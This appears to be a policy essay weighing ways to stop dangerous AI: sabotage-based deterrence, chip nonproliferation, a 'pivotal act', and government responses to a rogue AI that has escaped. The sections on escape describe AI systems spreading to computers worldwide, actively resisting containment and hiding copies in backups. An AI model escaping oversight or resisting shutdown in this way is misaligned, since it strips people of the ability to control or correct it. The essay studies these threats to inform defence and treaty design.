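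Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect its project. No defence can currently stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and might raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, they propose that states explain in advance how they would respond to dangerous projects, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope the fear of sabotage will push states towards verification.

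They reject voluntary moratoriums because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would collapse. The treaty from Scher and colleagues has both. Both plans include attacking a government's data centres as a last resort if it refuses to stop.

### Whether the threat would work

Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent an event that everyone can recognise, the launch of a weapon. AI improves gradually, however, and a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that leads to a better chatbot. If two sides disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance, one may cross the other's red line without knowing it. Inspections would help, but a state that allowed them would also show its rivals what to attack.

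A nuclear power can wait until an enemy has attacked and still retaliate, so it has little reason to strike first. Sabotage, however, has to come before a rival's AI project succeeds, which gives a state reason to act early on uncertain evidence. The target may itself have nuclear weapons, and might not accept that an attack on its data centres was only about AI.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. If the developer keeps copies of its weights and code elsewhere, destroying a data centre costs it money and perhaps delays it by some months. The attacker would have to be ready to strike again, against a target that had learned from the first attack.

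A more basic problem in a world of many builders is that the threat requires a large target. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on chips partly because training compute and benchmark performance have a correlation of over 95%. That relationship looks less dependable given the evidence from Anthropic described earlier, where recent progress came mostly from sources other than more training compute. A project on a few hundred chips in an office building would be difficult to find, and bombing it would be difficult to justify to the country it was in. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that MAIM requires keeping destabilising AI in the hands of rational actors.

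Many states could also make the threat, as in Scher and colleagues' treaty, which allows any member to act. This improves detection. If each of ten states has an independent 50% chance of noticing a secret project, at least one will notice it 99.9% of the time. But it also makes mistakes more likely. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a harmless project is dangerous, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with the most alarmed state deciding for everybody. Real intelligence services share information and make some of the same errors, so both figures are probably too high. Requiring two or three states to agree before anyone attacks would prevent many of the mistakes but cause some delay.

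### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Threats do little against people who don't mind dying or whom nobody can find. For them, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, which rests on three pillars:

- Compute security. Governments license every sale and resale of advanced chips, check that the chips are where the records say, and require chips to disable themselves if somebody moves them to a forbidden place.
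- Information security. Companies protect their weights and research against terrorists and disloyal employees, and states agree never to let anyone publish a model as capable as an expert virologist.
- AI security. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and check who is using them.

The information security pillar deliberately leaves out theft by superpowers, because stopping it could take years and would drive away the Chinese citizens who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the public release of a dangerous model a far greater threat than its theft by a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely than a government to use the model for a biological attack.

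Chip controls and safeguards on hosted models offer little protection once anyone can download a capable model, as GLM-5.3 has arguably shown for hacking. For biology, an agreement not to publish virologist-level models could still help, but it would have to include every country whose companies release leading open-weight models, above all China, and last until defences were ready. It wouldn't affect a group that trained its own model.

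### A single act to stop all rivals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that restraint could only postpone the danger, because better chips and published algorithms let weaker and weaker groups build AGI. He estimated that about five other groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining that ability. If the leading companies all held back, somebody less careful would eventually go ahead. Aligning one laboratory's AI doesn't stop another laboratory from building an unsafe one.

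Yudkowsky concluded that the first group to align a powerful AI would have to use it to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one. He called such a drastic step a pivotal act, and gave the example of destroying all the world's graphics chips, though only to illustrate the scale of the task. He also thought that any AI capable of such an act would be dangerous, so the group would have to align it on the first serious attempt.

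The system would have to find every rival project, including secret ones, and disable their hardware in many countries at once. A few people at a company or in a government would decide to do this, probably without telling anyone. The system would then have to keep finding and disabling new projects indefinitely, because factories can make new chips and researchers would remember how to use them.

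Many people doubt that such an act is feasible. Christiano replied in 2022 that aligned AI could reduce the danger in less dramatic ways, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow. The lags reported earlier suggest that the first project might have only a few months before others reached the same level. On Yudkowsky's argument, a lead that short makes the act more urgent, but it also makes the first project less likely to be far enough ahead to succeed.

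Others object that no company has the right to do it. The people whose computers the system destroyed would have had no vote, and they would have to trust the group to give up its power afterwards. Yudkowsky could answer that legitimacy means little if everyone dies. That is a strong reply if the alternative is extinction, but the group making that judgment would also gain the power, and it could be wrong about both the danger and its own AI.

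The plan could also start the war it was meant to make unnecessary. A nuclear power that saw its data centres fail would probably treat the failure as an attack. It might act even sooner if it learned of the plan, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage projects of this kind. The researcher Andrew Critch warned in 2022 that an AI company would be harder for others to trust or cooperate with if it merely intended a pivotal act.

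The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some people argued for using that advantage to stop the Soviet Union from getting them, but it did not. This is a partial test, but it supports the view, which Seth Herd applied to AGI, that the leader may hesitate until the chance has gone. By 2025, MIRI had moved on to proposing a treaty.

### Responding to an AI that has escaped

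If prevention fails, governments may have to deal with an AI system that has spread to computers around the world, and they would first have to work out what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible, because that would shape the international response. Investigators could ask each developer if there were only three, but if there were hundreds, some of them secret, a government might easily blame an enemy state for an accident somewhere else.

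Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, matches the response to the severity of the incident. If an escape is accidental and people can still contain it, automatic circuit breakers should cut the system off. If the AI is actively resisting, the response should escalate in steps. In the worst cases containment would be impossible, so the only useful measure is to reduce, in advance, the number of systems an AI could attack.

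*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers three extreme responses that a government could in principle carry out quickly and alone. It could release specialised AI to hunt down the rogue system, shut down the global internet, or set off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. All three have a doubtful chance of success and could do enormous damage. The specialised AI might also get out of control. An internet shutdown would cut off hospitals, banks and the people organising the response, but copies of the rogue system on disconnected machines would survive. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

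Even after a successful response, somebody has to restore essential services without restoring the AI, which might have left copies in backups. If its weights were public, anyone could start it again. The response also does nothing to stop an independent builder from repeating the mistake.

Emergency measures such as shutting down the internet also become less practical as the number of builders grows. If each builder has a 1% chance each year of letting a dangerous system escape, five builders would cause about one escape every 20 years, and a country might survive losing the internet that often. With 500 builders, there would be about five escapes a year, and a country could not survive a shutdown for each one.

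### Uranium and encryption

Supporters of a treaty often point to nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Only four countries outside it have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which left. Nuclear material stayed scarce because enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants that inspectors and spies can find. Governments also used sabotage and force, as in the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

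Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that few factories can make them. But Toner's comparison points out that AI systems need fewer chips every year, while the material needed for a bomb doesn't fall in the same way. Anyone can also copy model weights, which is impossible with uranium. The standard of success is also different. The world has lived with four additional nuclear powers, partly because they can deter one another, but Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence built outside their treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

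Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them, is a less encouraging precedent. Until 1996 the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, and proposed that such software include a way for the government to read private messages. These controls failed once ordinary computers could run the software and anyone could copy it. Protesters printed the source code of one method on T-shirts. Courts and the government eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

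Scher and colleagues cite the same export rules as a precedent for restricting AI research. The rules show that a government can impose such limits, but they are little evidence that the limits last. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their precedents show only that a measure is politically possible.

An encryption program is complete once it is written, whereas a published method for training general AI is useless without the chips. Unlike AI, encryption is also mainly a defensive tool, so its spread did more good than harm. The government's failure to contain it is good evidence that software is hard to control, but not that losing control of dangerous AI would turn out well.

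Each precedent fits a different way of getting AI. Training a frontier model from scratch still resembles making a nuclear bomb, because it takes a large, visible facility. Downloading a model resembles downloading an encryption program. As training gets cheaper, training a model from scratch will also become more like downloading an encryption program.

### The cost in surveillance and liberty

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose judging how extraordinary a government measure is by three factors: whether it responds to expected rather than actual harm, whether it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and whether it bypasses the normal process of government, such as through an emergency order. A measure can be extraordinary without meeting all three, but the more it meets, the stronger its justification should be.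 It also needs a stronger justification if a less restrictive alternative exists.

Applied to the proposals above, the test gives roughly these results:

| Measure | Acts before the harm | Restricts people not responsible | Bypasses normal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ratified by legislatures | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Secret sabotage of a rival's project | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Pivotal act by the first AGI project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
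| Internet shutdown after an AI escapes | No | Yes | Probably |

The treaty does better than sabotage on the last factor because legislatures could debate it and courts could review the laws implementing it. But in an emergency, the head of its technical body could tighten the limits immediately, for 30 days at a time without the council's approval. The treaty's restrictions would also affect many researchers who had done nothing wrong.

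Kapoor and Narayanan warn that such powers tend to grow. They regard US export controls on chips as modest, but think serious nonproliferation would lead to licences for releasing models, limits on open weights, and government control over which research people may publish. They challenge supporters to say where they would stop. Scher and colleagues meet this challenge by giving exact limits, although the technical body could change them as AI improved.

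Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse for liberty. If a private company builds and controls a superintelligence, one to ten people might end up with more power than any government has ever had. A treaty would prevent that while it lasted. But it would also leave officials in Washington and Beijing with lasting authority over computing and research, so its supporters need to explain how anyone else could hold those officials to account.

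The test doesn't settle how likely the harm must be to justify these measures. If extinction is a real risk, waiting for proof is not an option, because nobody would survive to learn from it. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or that better defences would be enough, can reasonably find the same measures intolerable.

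Enforcing a treaty also restricts liberty more as building AI gets cheaper. Monitoring clusters of more than 16 advanced chips would affect companies and universities but very few private individuals. If consumer computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI, governments would have to monitor those too for the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues to work. The researchers doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable even if it is.
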